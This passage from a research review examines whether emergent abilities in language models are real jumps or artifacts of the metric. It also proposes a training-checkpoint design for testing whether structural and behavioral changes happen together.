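Here $c$ is a constant, $p$ is the probability of getting one token right, and $K$ is the number of tokens in the answer, all of which must be right. They treat errors on different tokens as independent. They admit this is false, but it is close enough to reproduce the published curves.

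Under this model, accuracy passes one half when the loss per token falls below $0.69/K$, which is 0.69 nats for a one-token answer and 0.14 nats for a five-token answer. If the loss per token is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, the five-token skill takes 25 times as many steps to reach that accuracy as the one-token skill, which is a longer lag than most in the table.

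Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on two arithmetic tasks with the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. On the same outputs, the token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the abilities previously labeled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. When they rescored the LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a suitable threshold.

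"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" does not claim that real jumps are impossible. Its evidence for smoothness is also limited, because the GPT-3 family had only four sizes. The largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest, so an abrupt change between those two would look gradual.

Several replies measure the same models with different metrics. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* reported that BERT's abrupt changes still appear with continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested training checkpoints on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then improved.

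The most detailed answer, from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), concerns training time. The study used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights and ten random seeds per size. An ability counted as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model's top prediction was the correct next token. Some small models never learned to repeat a sequence of numbers, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. When models learned the task varied widely between seeds, but larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints.

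They then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing probability, so the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns. But they had chosen those heads because each raised the probability on the same prompt, which biases the test toward this result. The 16 heads are also a third of all the heads in the model, a Pythia with 70 million weights. The jump and the new attention patterns appeared between the same two checkpoints, so the experiment shows that the jump depends on the patterns but not which came first.

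Baherwani and colleagues tested the dependence more directly on an artificial task in which each output bit depends on three of 16 input bits. A one-layer transformer learned one output bit at a time, with a sudden drop in loss for each. When the researchers biased its attention toward the right inputs from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. As in the clamping experiments, the abruptness came from parts that had to be learned together.

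However, switching from accuracy to probability doesn't fully answer the objection. If a model's log-odds for the right token rise at a steady rate, its probability follows a logistic curve, which is flat, then steep, then flat. The loss is a better test because it is already a logarithm. The sudden improvement in modular addition also appears in the loss. For the Pythia abilities, plotting the log-odds across closely spaced checkpoints would show whether their rate of increase changes.

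The disagreement continues in 2026, partly because the two sides measure different things. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) still attributes apparently sharp emergence largely to nonlinear metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but that others persist. In particular, models of the same size can split into those that solve a task and those that fail it, depending on the seed. Averaging over seeds then gives a gradual curve even if every model jumps. The evidence supports real jumps in some individual training runs, but it doesn't show that every reported jump across model sizes is real. Each case needs a check with a continuous metric, and *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends varying the prompts and looking for internal measures that change before behavior does.

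### A design that would test concurrence

No study in the table combines closely spaced checkpoints, several seeds and an intervention during training on a language model of realistic size. Checkpoint spacing is the easiest of these to fix. If each checkpoint comes 10 percent later than the last, about 73 of them cover steps 100 to 100,000, and any measured ratio is accurate to about 10 percent. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, but most are 1,000 steps apart. Around step 1,000, when induction heads form, neighboring checkpoints differ by a factor of two. If the same number of checkpoints were spaced at equal ratios from step 100 on, they would be less than 5 percent apart.

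Researchers should measure the lag separately in each run and report how it varies. If either order of two changes were equally likely, three runs would all show the same order a quarter of the time, five runs one time in 16, and ten runs one time in 512. If the timing of one change varies between seeds, as it did for Baherwani and colleagues, and the other marker moves with it, their coincidence is much harder to attribute to a shared schedule.

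Each lag also needs an interval that accounts for the gaps between checkpoints, as in the calculation for Xu's models. Researchers should fix the dating rule and its settings before looking at the curves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis, so researchers should also date the changes with a second rule. To call two changes concurrent, they would have to set a maximum ratio in advance, such as 1.2, and show that the whole interval lies below it. Failing to detect a lag isn't enough, because sparse checkpoints can hide a real one.

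The design also needs control markers that shouldn't change with the circuit, such as heads in the same layers that don't belong to it and abilities that don't need it. Training from step 100 to step 100,000 spans about ten doublings. If unrelated markers change at random points on that scale, about one in ten will change within any given doubling, so a researcher who tracks 30 of them should expect about three coincidences.

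The same controls make interventions more informative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines specificity as the effect on the target behavior divided by the total effect on the target and control behaviors. If removing a head lowers the target score by 30 points and each of two control scores by 10, its specificity is 0.6. Researchers could apply the same measure to timing. They would delay the structure by different amounts, as Wang and Murfet did by reweighting the data, and record how far each marker shifts. If the structure produces the ability, the ability should shift by about the same ratio as the structure, and the controls should not shift.
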